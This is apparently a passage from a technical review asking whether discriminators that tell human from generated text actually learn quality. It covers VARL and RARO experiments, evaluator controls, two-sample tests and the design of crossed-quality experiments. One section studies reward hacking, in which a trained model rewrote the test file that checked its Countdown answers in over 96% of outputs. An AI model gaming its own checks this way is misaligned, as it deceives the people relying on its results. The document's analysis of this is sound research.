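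The descriptions hide each story's length, but they also give the discriminator information about quality that the source labels don't contain. Gemini was instructed to identify plot holes, assess how well structured and engaging each story was, and judge whether it was original or clichéd. The discriminator was therefore comparing Gemini's opinions of human stories with its opinions of generated ones. If Gemini found more plot holes in the generated stories, the discriminator could penalise plot holes without being able to find any itself. The better results with descriptions are good evidence for the method, but weaker evidence that a discriminator can learn quality from source labels.

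Hiding a feature from the discriminator also leaves the generator free to change it. In the bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator received the finished program without the reasoning that preceded it, so nothing encouraged the model to reason as a person would.

### Did the discriminator recognise cheating?

In Damani and colleagues' third experiment, the generator played Countdown, where the player combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54. The generator returned one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. The instructions were to leave the test alone, but training rewarded any solution that passed the version of the test that the generator returned. The generator could therefore easily cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything.

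The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so the "real" text here was also machine-written. Of these demonstrations, 10% contained cheating. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned first from them and then by reinforcement learning. When the reward was the test alone, the model cheated in more than 96% of its outputs, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With VARL, it cheated in 1%, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

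Multiplying the two parts of the reward was important. If they were added, a cheating output would earn 1 + 0 = 1 even if the discriminator was certain it was generated. An honest attempt that succeeds one time in five and gets 0.5 from the discriminator would average only 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. With multiplication, the cheating output earns 0 and the honest attempt averages 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In the experiment, adding the parts gave much worse results on this task but made little difference on bug fixing.

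Cheating rose around step 30 of the VARL run and then fell back almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of generated output. This explanation needs no notion of wrongdoing. Suppose a perfect discriminator could detect only whether the test file had been altered, and 10% of the demonstrations had an altered one. Its scores would depend on how often the generator's passing outputs cheated:

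| Generated outputs that cheat | Score for cheating | Score for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

When cheating is common, the score strongly penalises it. When cheating becomes rarer than in the demonstrations, the score rewards it, because an altered test is then more likely to come from o4-mini. A discriminator that measured only frequency would therefore push the cheating rate towards 10%, the rate in the demonstrations.

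The observed rate was 1%, so something else must have kept it down. The discriminator might have come to treat cheating as bad in itself, but there are three simpler explanations. First, half of the discriminator's generated examples came from the whole history of the run, including the period when cheating was common. If 30% of those stored outputs cheated and only 1% of the recent ones did, 15.5% of all its generated examples would be cheating. Cheating would then score 0.39 and honest work 0.52, so training would keep discouraging cheating after it had almost disappeared. Second, a generator that hardly ever cheats produces hardly any cheating outputs for the score to reward. Third, Qwen may have altered the test in a different way from o4-mini, in which case the discriminator could recognise Qwen's version.

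The demonstrations determine whether training pushes the generator towards cheating or away from it. If 90% of them had cheated, the same calculation would favour cheating until the generator did it 90% of the time. Damani and colleagues say that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking, and that it helps when the demonstrations contain desirable behaviour.

### A critic that checks the answer

VARL's discriminator kept outputs close to the demonstrations, but training on its score alone didn't meaningfully improve accuracy on Countdown or in bug fixing. Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, seems at first to contradict this, because it improves reasoning without an automatic check.

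RARO uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and gives an answer. The critic sees that answer and an expert's answer to the same question, without being told which is which, then reasons about them and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's answer, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer. On the mathematics tasks, a tie gives the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6, so the critic does better to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's.

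Cai and colleagues tested the method on a version of Countdown with a target of 24, on the DeepMath collection of math problems, and on poetry. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the first two and, for poetry, the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to a published poem on the same theme.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuned on expert answers | RARO | Trained with an automatic check |
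|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

On Countdown, the critic was almost as useful as an automatic check. On DeepMath, RARO did much worse than the check but better than every other method that didn't use one. The best of those other methods reached 49.3% at the larger size.

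The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the smaller DeepMath model.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No stored examples of past answers | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. Without stored examples, the policy appeared to cycle through tricks that the critic no longer detected. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output a tie every time.

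### Why one critic learned correctness and the other didn't

The version without reasoning explains much of the difference from VARL. Its accuracy was 35.9%, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its critic ended up outputting a tie every time. VARL's discriminator also gives its score without written reasoning. An expression such as 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) doesn't look more or less correct than similar expressions, and the way to find out whether it equals 24 is to calculate it. A critic that can write out the calculation has a way to learn correctness that a simple classifier doesn't.

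RARO and VARL also differ in the instructions they give the model. RARO uses source labels to decide which verdicts to reward, but the example prompts that Cai and colleagues print don't instruct the critic to identify the expert's answer. On the mathematics tasks, the instruction is to determine "which one is correct". The critic therefore starts with the idea of correctness and some ability to check it, and training rewards it for using both, because the expert's answer is usually right and the policy's is often wrong. VARL's discriminator also begins as a language model, but with a new component that converts its internal state into a score, and it gets no instructions about what to look for.

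The critic also has few shortcuts. In the printed mathematics examples, it compares final answers such as "π" and "−8π/3" without the reasoning that produced them. These answers have almost no style, so correctness is nearly the only useful difference between them. A complete Python program, by contrast, has variable names, layout and an edit size, which are easier for the critic to use than correctness. Removing the reasoning works like the descriptions of the stories, except that the remaining feature, correctness, is the one the researchers wanted to reward.

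VARL's null result and RARO's gains are therefore compatible. A discriminator trained on source labels can learn to measure correctness when the real answers are correct, the generated ones often aren't, the discriminator can check both, and there are few easier cues to the source. The experiments used different models, tasks and training methods, so they can't show which condition matters most. RARO's own comparison without reasoning is the clearest evidence for any single condition.

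Cai and colleagues also had the trained critic choose among the policy's own answers in a knockout tournament. Choosing from 16 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%, and a tournament on Countdown raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%. A critic trained with source labels could therefore rank a single generator's answers by correctness, though some of that ability presumably came from the underlying language model.

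For poetry, the critic was instructed to compare two poems as an expert and professor of creative writing, and it couldn't use a calculation to check its judgment. In one printed example, it wrote that the second poem refers directly to the sinking of the Titanic, and later that the same poem doesn't explicitly use tragedy. Its rewards oscillated during training, although the poems improved overall. At the largest model size, the tournament raised GPT-5's average rating of the poems from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100, but the share preferred to published poems stayed at 25.0%. The medium-sized model's share rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points on each figure. Training with the critic produced a model that wrote much better poems than fine-tuning did, but the critic was far less useful for picking out that model's best poems.

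## Experiments that separate learned quality from memorisation and shortcuts

Cai and colleagues' critic could pick out a model's correct mathematical answers but was little help in finding its best poems, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Anyone who wants to use a discriminator's score to measure quality has to test the discriminator on the kind of text it will score. Several tests are needed because different explanations often predict the same result. For example, a discriminator that counts words and one that recognises good writing can both be highly accurate on held-out text.

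The table gives the result to expect if a single explanation accounted for everything the discriminator does. It assumes that the generated text in training was worse than the human text. The test texts were not in the discriminator's training data, except where a row mentions training accuracy.

| Test | Memorisation | Shortcut | Generator habits | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new text from the same sources | About 50% | High | High | High |
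| Training accuracy with shuffled labels | High | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Human text against human text, with half prepared like the generated text | About 50% | Above 50% if preparation is the cue | About 50% | About 50% |
| Accuracy after matching length, topic and format | About 50% | About 50% | High | High |
| Accuracy on a held-out generator in a new domain | About 50% | High if the new data share the shortcut | Lower unless the generators share habits | High if the new generator writes worse than people |
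| Accuracy on human and generated text of equal quality | About 50% | High unless matched | High | About 50% |
| Choosing the better of two matched human texts | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% unless people share the habit | Above 50% |
| Choosing the better of two matched texts from one generator | About 50% | About 50% | Above 50% if the habit is a fault | Above 50% |
| Score as good human text gets steadily worse | No clear trend | No change if the cue stays intact | Falls only if the damage resembles the habit | Falls at every step |
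| Ranking of texts after retraining against another generator | Changes | Stays if the data share the shortcut | Changes unless the generators share habits | Stays, and agrees with readers |

Real discriminators usually combine several of these, so their results will fall between the columns.

### Controls with a known answer

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a dialogue system had fooled a good evaluator or a bad one, so they tested their evaluators on four tasks for which they knew how a perfect evaluator would perform.

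| Positive examples | Negative examples | Perfect evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 50% |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 50% |
| Human dialogues | Dialogues made of random utterances | 100% |
| Human dialogues | The same, with each reply replaced by the utterance after it | 100% |

For the last task, suppose one person asks where the station is, another answers "Two streets down", and the first says "Thanks". The negative example uses "Thanks" as the answer to the question. A person wrote every word in it, so the evaluator can succeed only by detecting that the reply doesn't fit.

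The evaluator reliability error is the average difference, over the four tasks, between an evaluator's accuracy and the ideal accuracy, which is 50% for two tasks and 100% for the other two. A coin toss is 50% accurate on every task, so its reliability error is 0.25. Li and colleagues' four evaluators scored between 0.152 and 0.232. The worst, which used only single words, was barely better than a coin toss. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments with a neural evaluator that scored 0.193, because it was simpler to train than the best one. If all of its error came from the two tasks with an ideal accuracy of 100%, its accuracy on them averaged only 61%.

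Replies chosen by beam search fooled the evaluator 3.7% of the time, while sampled replies fooled it 37.2% of the time, even though some were nonsense such as "objects pick objects up objects". The researchers therefore trained another classifier to tell each system's replies from random human replies. It was 94.2% accurate for beam search but only 67.9% for sampling, because the sampled replies had so little to do with the conversation that they were hard to distinguish from human replies from other conversations.

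These controls can expose an incompetent evaluator, but none of them compares a good relevant reply with a poor relevant one. A discriminator could therefore have a reliability error of zero and still be unable to rank two sensible replies by quality.

Comparing human text with human text is more useful if half of the human reviews first go through every processing step used on the generated reviews, including conversion to the same file format and punctuation cleaning. If a new discriminator can then separate the two halves, it must be using differences left by that processing, because people wrote both. This test would detect leftover line breaks, but not a difference in topic or length between the original human and generated reviews.

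### Two-sample tests and shuffled labels

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) shows how to calculate how far above 50% a classifier's accuracy must be to count as evidence that two samples come from different distributions. If the distributions are identical, accuracy on n held-out examples is approximately normal, with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 held-out texts, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and 95% of results should fall between 46.9% and 53.1%.

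One experiment applied the test to papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference. When both samples were papers on Bayesian inference, the test wrongly reported a difference in one of 500 trials. When one sample was about Bayesian inference and the other about deep learning, it found a difference every time. This doesn't show that one group of papers was better written, since words such as "markov" and "infer" were among the strongest signs of a Bayesian paper.

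Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifiers also separated generated pictures of bedrooms and faces from photographs almost perfectly, however good or bad the pictures looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels. When the researchers replaced the pixels with features from a network trained to recognise ordinary photographs, different generators got different scores. Limiting what the classifiers could use made the comparison more informative, but the researchers had to decide which features mattered.

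Shuffling the labels gives the "real" and "generated" classes the same distribution. The researcher keeps the same reviews, assigns the two labels at random, and retrains the discriminator from scratch. The text is then unrelated to the label, so held-out accuracy should be about 50%. If it is clearly higher, something is wrong with the experiment. For instance, copies of one review may have received the same random label and ended up in both the training set and the test set.

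Training accuracy with shuffled labels measures how much the network can memorise, because shuffling leaves no real pattern to learn. A network that reaches 99% can memorise nearly the whole training set. It may not have done so when trained on the correct labels, because real patterns are often easier to learn than a list of examples. A gap between training and held-out accuracy with the correct labels is evidence that it did.

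In dialogue, shuffling the pairs of messages and replies also tests whether a discriminator measures relevance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab test whether two variables are related by comparing the original pairs with randomly rearranged ones. The same method would work for email by keeping all the messages and replies but changing which reply goes with which message. If the discriminator's scores hardly change, they depend little on what each reply is answering, so they can't be measuring relevance.

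### Changing the dataset and the share of good text

In *UNION*, Guan and Huang (2020) tested whether a score still matches readers' judgements when the texts change. UNION is a classifier trained to distinguish human-written stories from damaged copies of them. A program makes these copies by repeating phrases or sentences, substituting words or sentences, reordering sentences, and adding or removing "not". None of the training text comes from a generator, so UNION is not a discriminator in the sense used here.

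Guan and Huang compared UNION with an ordinary discriminator trained on human stories and the output of the same generators that wrote the test stories. Seven people judged whether each of 400 short generated stories was reasonable. The correlation with their judgments was 0.37 for UNION's scores and 0.04 for the discriminator's. On 200 longer stories, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.06. Both classifiers started from the same pretrained network, so the difference probably comes from the negative examples. UNION's were based on faults that people had chosen before training, such as repetition and broken logic.

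The discriminator's correlation of 0.04 is poor, given that discriminators had some success ranking generated news continuations and chat replies. But only 19 of the 400 short stories counted as reasonable, so the discriminator may have had few chances to rank a good story above a bad one. With 400 stories, the true correlation could also be as high as about 0.14.

In the dataset-drift test, each classifier was trained on one collection of stories and tested on the other. UNION's correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.20 on the short stories and from 0.37 to 0.29 on the longer ones. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, fell from 0.23 to 0.13 on the short stories and from 0.22 to 0.16 on the longer ones. No result was reported for the ordinary discriminator, though it would matter most for the question of what discriminators learn.

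The quality-drift test changes the share of good stories. Guan and Huang drew eight test sets from the short stories. If k of the seven annotators found a story reasonable, it had a probability of

1 / (|I − k| + 1)

of entering set I. A story with one favourable vote always entered set 1, while a story with seven had a one in seven chance. Later sets contained more of the better stories. UNION had the highest correlation on all eight sets and varied the least. MoverScore, which compares the meaning of a story with a human-written one, did much better on the worst stories than on the best.

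A discriminator that recognises only gibberish should fail this test, because most of the gibberish has been removed. But the test mixes stories from four generators, so a discriminator can still do well by recognising the generators that tend to write better.

### How pooled data mislead

Suppose readers rate an equal mixture of human and generated reviews out of ten. The human reviews average 6.2 and the generated ones 5.0, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8. Each group's average is 0.6 from the overall average, so the source contributes 0.6² = 0.36 to the variance. Differences within the groups contribute 0.8² = 0.64. The total variance is 1, so source explains 36% of the variance in quality.

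A discriminator that gives every human review a score of 1 and every generated review a score of 0 has a correlation with quality of √0.36 = 0.6, which would be a good result in many evaluation papers. But it can't rank reviews from the same source, because it gives them all the same score.

Pairwise accuracy has the same problem. If the ratings are normally distributed, the human review is better in 86% of pairs that contain one human and one generated review. About half of all pairs drawn from the pool are mixed in this way, and the discriminator is at chance on the rest, so it picks the better review about 68% of the time.

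The correlation also depends on which group is better. If the generated reviews averaged 6.2 and the human ones 5.0, the same discriminator would have a correlation of −0.6. In *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026), AI essays had almost perfect scores for coherence and logic, well above the human essays, while the human essays made less common arguments. The scores came from automatic measures, so they don't prove that readers would prefer the AI essays, but they show how easily the sign of the correlation could change.

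Something similar affected UNION in *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a later study that collected ratings for 200 short and 200 longer stories from each of five generators. Across all five generators, UNION's correlation with the ratings was 0.41 for short stories and 0.33 for longer ones. Within single generators, it averaged 0.19 for short stories (range 0.10 to 0.32) and 0.09 for longer ones (range 0.02 to 0.15). Much of UNION's apparent skill seems to have come from telling better generators from worse ones. But part of the drop may have occurred because stories from one generator usually vary less in quality, which lowers the correlation even for a good metric.

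In machine translation research, *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes three ways to correlate scores with ratings. "No-grouping" correlates all scores and ratings together, "group-by-system" calculates a correlation for each translation system and averages the results, and "group-by-item" compares only translations of the same sentence. Within-source ranking is a form of group-by-system.

Grouping by system isn't enough on its own. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced "sentinel" metrics, which get too little information to judge a translation properly. One sentinel reads only the original sentence and not the translation, so any method of comparison that ranks it highly is suspect (*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, 2025). According to *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), the sentinels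 showed that both pooling all the data and grouping by system can be unfair. This is probably because some sentences are harder to translate than others, so a metric can predict bad translations without reading them.

The same could happen with reviews. If people write better reviews of novels than of phone chargers, a score based only on the product will rank human reviews more accurately than chance. The two reviews in a pair must therefore be about the same product as well as from the same source. Researchers could also build two sentinels, one that outputs only a review's source and one that outputs only its product. In a sound experiment, both should do no better than guessing.

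### Crossing source with quality

The most direct experiment tests the discriminator on good and poor human text and good and poor generated text. The researcher first trains it in the usual way, on ordinary human and generated reviews. The four test groups are kept out of training because quality would not help to identify the source within them, so training on them would not teach the discriminator to judge quality.

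Suppose we have four reviews of the same paperback, two written by people and two generated, each a plain paragraph of about 80 words. One human review explains what the book does well and where it drags, and the other is too vague to be useful. One generated review is as useful as the good human one, and the other repeats itself. The invented scores below show how three discriminators might judge the four reviews.

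| Review | Recognises only source | Recognises only repetition | Recognises quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good human | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Poor human | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Good generated | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Poor generated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The discriminator that recognises only repetition ranks the generated pair correctly but gives the human pair equal scores. A researcher who tested only generated text would wrongly conclude that it had learned quality. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern on Reddit, where a discriminator helped to rank a model's replies but hardly helped to rank people's.

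If the human and generated texts are equally good on average, a discriminator that has learned only quality would identify their source correctly 50% of the time. Any higher accuracy must come from something other than quality. Detection accuracy therefore measures what the discriminator has learned about source apart from quality, and its ranking of texts from the same source separately measures what it has learned about quality.

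Both generated reviews in a pair must come from the same model with the same settings. If the good ones came from a new model and the poor ones from an old one, the discriminator could rank them by recognising the model. The discriminator's training data should also exclude at least one generator and at least one domain. Success on a held-out generator in a held-out domain would be much harder to explain by patterns specific to the training text.

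The good and poor human texts in each pair should come from writers with similar backgrounds. If most of the poor texts came from non-native speakers and most of the good ones from native speakers, a discriminator could appear to rank quality when it was reacting to language background. Schnell describes a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues of seven AI detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Eighteen of the essays were labeled AI-generated by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. According to Schnell, AI assistance made the essays look more human to the detectors.

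Statistical adjustment keeps more texts than exact matching, which discards many. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* subtracts each domain's average before correlating detector scores with features of the writing, and in a separate analysis removes whatever the logarithm of the word count can predict. The length adjustment works only if length has the assumed relationship with the score. Matching doesn't depend on this assumption, but it controls only for features that researchers thought to match.

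Either approach can remove real quality along with the shortcut. A longer review may be better than a shorter one because it mentions the cracked binding as well as the plot. If the researcher forces both reviews to the same length, the experiment tests whether the discriminator can recognise quality apart from length, which is a narrower ability than recognising a good review. A sensible report would give the ranking before and after matching.

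### How many pairs it takes

Suppose a discriminator picks the better of two human reviews 55% of the time. To distinguish this from guessing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

independent pairs. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, the 0.25 from the variance of a coin toss, and the 0.05 from the difference between 55% and 50%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test looks only for accuracy above 50%, so at the 5% level their formula gives a higher power for 784 examples, about 88%. At the 2.5% level, which corresponds to the two-sided 5% level, it also gives 80%.

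The required number of pairs rises quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting an accuracy of 60% takes 196 pairs, while detecting 52.2% takes about 4,000. Gao and colleagues had about 5,000 pairs, and 52.2% was their discriminators' best result on upvotes.

Reusing reviews across pairs would save money, but the pairs would no longer be independent. Forty reviews can form 780 pairs, but each review appears in 39 of them, so one unusual review affects 39 comparisons. An experiment with 784 independent pairs therefore needs 1,568 reviews, plus another 1,568 for each additional source the researcher wants to test separately. Showing that a discriminator ranks generated text 5 points more accurately than human text would take about 1,568 pairs of each kind, because both accuracies are uncertain.

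Errors in the quality labels increase these numbers. If the discriminator is right on 60% of pairs and the label is right on 75%, and their errors are independent, they agree on

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

of the pairs. The researcher sees 55% and needs 784 pairs instead of 196. Taking the majority of five such readers would make the label right about 90% of the time and raise the agreement to about 58%, which takes roughly 310 pairs. Five readers for 310 pairs means 1,550 judgments, about twice as many as one reader for 784 pairs, but far fewer reviews to find and match.

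### Who decides which text is better

More readers help only if they are judging the right thing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August et al., 2021), 780 online workers each read five texts, drawn from stories, news articles and recipes, and rated how likely a person was to have written them. They identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the generated texts came from GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3, a later and larger model. Their agreement with one another was close to zero.

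The workers' explanations often contradicted each other. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training. Accuracy rose to 52% with written advice, 53% with comparing pairs of texts, and 55% with practice on three examples, which was the only statistically significant improvement. After practising on examples, the workers also gave content as their reason twice as often, so the training changed what they paid attention to more than it changed their accuracy.

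The study shows that asking "Does this look human?" is a bad way to get quality labels, because for text like GPT-3's the answers would be almost pure noise. It doesn't show whether people can agree on which text is better, since the workers judged only its source. Clark and colleagues recommend tasks in which readers have a reason to care about the content, such as judging whether advice is helpful. For book reviews, readers could say which of two reviews better helped them decide whether to buy the book.

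More specific instructions can produce much better agreement. For OpenMEVA, workers rated stories from 1 to 5 and took off points for repetition, unrelated events, contradictions and general chaos. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 for short stories and 0.71 for longer ones.

Some of that agreement came from screening. Guan and colleagues showed each worker five generated stories, a human story and a deliberately damaged one, and rejected the worker's ratings if the human story got less than 4 points or the damaged one got more than 2. This removed 39% of the assignments for short stories and 75% for longer ones. The check on the damaged story is reasonable, but the check on the human story assumes that human stories are good, an assumption the crossed design is supposed to avoid. It would exclude a reader who correctly identified a poor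 human story. Texts whose quality is obvious to everyone would make better checks, including some poor human writing and some good generated writing.

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers and general readers often preferred different passages, so a discriminator could rank text correctly for one group and incorrectly for the other. Researchers should decide beforehand whose judgement counts for the intended use, and report results separately for each group.

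### Damaging good text step by step

Researchers can avoid some of these disagreements by making the poor text themselves. They take a good human-written review and produce versions with one, two, four and eight faults of the same kind. They don't need to ask anyone whether a review with eight contradictions is worse than one with none. A score that measures quality should fall as the number of faults rises.

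OpenMEVA includes a simpler form of this test, with intact and damaged stories but no graded steps. A program introduces one kind of fault at a time. The figures below are correlations between UNION's score and whether a short story was intact.

| Fault | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Repeated phrase or sentence | 0.55 |
| Repetition in different words | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 0.17 |
| Events in the wrong order | 0.18 |
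| Cause and effect reversed | 0.14 |

UNION recognised repetition much better than faulty logic, although its training examples included both. A single correlation with readers' ratings would have hidden this.

The benchmark also contains harmless changes that should not affect the score. Replacing words with synonyms had a modest effect on UNION, with a correlation of 0.22. Typing errors in fewer than 2% of the words had a correlation of 0.60, so a few typos affected the score at least as consistently as a repeated sentence did. Passing this part of the test means little by itself, because a metric that gave every story the same score would be perfectly robust, as Guan and colleagues point out.

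Damaged text can also show whether a classifier has learned faults in general or only the ones it was trained on. When Guan and Huang retrained UNION without examples of repetition, its correlation with readers' judgments on a set of repetitive and reasonable stories dropped from 0.69 to 0.47. The set had only 43 stories, but the drop is in the expected direction. An ordinary discriminator gets its examples of faults from a generator, so it is unlikely to learn faults that the generator doesn't have.

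Bakhtin and colleagues' discriminators gave real passages higher scores after words were swapped or replaced, so they failed a basic version of the test. Passing wouldn't be conclusive, because a program can damage text in ways that neither people nor language models would, and a discriminator might score the result lower just because it is strange. Recognising damage is also easier than recognising excellence. A harder version would score an editor's successive revisions of a mediocre review to see whether the score rises as the review improves.

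### Retraining against another generator

The remaining test keeps the human text the same and changes the generator. The researcher trains one discriminator against generator A and another against generator B, then has both rank the same new human reviews. If the discriminators are perfect, their logits are log p − log q_A and log p − log q_B, where p is the human distribution and q_A and q_B are the generators' distributions. Subtracting the first from the second cancels p and leaves log q_A − log q_B, so any difference between the rankings comes from the generators.

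If A tends to repeat itself and B tends to flatter every author, the discriminator trained against B will give a low score to a human review full of praise, while the discriminator trained against A may not. A ranking that changes this much can't be a ranking by quality, since the reviews haven't changed.

In practice, discriminators trained on the same data can also rank texts differently because they started from different random values. Before changing the generator, the researcher should retrain the discriminator against generator A several times from different starting values and measure how much the ranking changes. The type of network should stay the same throughout. In *LLMTrace*, poetry was the hardest kind of text for one detector and among the easiest for another with a different design.

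A ranking that survives could still reflect habits that A and B share, as models trained on similar text often do, or a shortcut in how the researchers collected the human reviews. It therefore has to be compared with readers' judgements, and the two discriminators' agreement is evidence of quality only if readers also agree.

### Which parts researchers have run

Several groups, including Bakhtin and colleagues, Xia and colleagues, and Stowe and Patil, have tested detectors on held-out generators and domains and measured whether they could identify a text's source. Their results can rule out that a detector relies on patterns specific to one generator, but they don't show whether it can rank texts by quality.

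Gao and colleagues came closest to running the human half of the crossed design. They matched pairs of Reddit comments for topic and timing but not length, and used feedback such as upvotes instead of quality ratings. Deng and colleagues tested the generated half with continuations of the same news passages, but chose judges for their ability to recognise real text. Chakrabarty and colleagues used expert readers, but paired each human passage with a generated one, so the preferences don't rank passages from the same source against each other. Bahri and colleagues had readers rate web pages, but nobody knew which pages were human-written and which were generated.

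Damani and colleagues tried to train a bug-fixing model on the discriminator's score alone. This is another kind of test, because if the score measured correctness, training on it should have produced more correct programs.

None of these studies compared matched good and poor text, both human and generated, in one experiment and checked the ranking on a held-out generator. The number of judgments required doesn't seem to be the obstacle. With 784 pairs of human reviews, 784 pairs from a held-out generator and five readers for each pair, the main comparison would take 7,840 judgments. Gârbacea and colleagues collected 18,000 in 2019, although each of theirs required reading one review rather than two. Researchers would also have to rate a larger collection first to find enough good and poor reviews of the same products. They would then need new readers for the final comparison, because some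 reviews will have looked good or poor in the first round only by chance.
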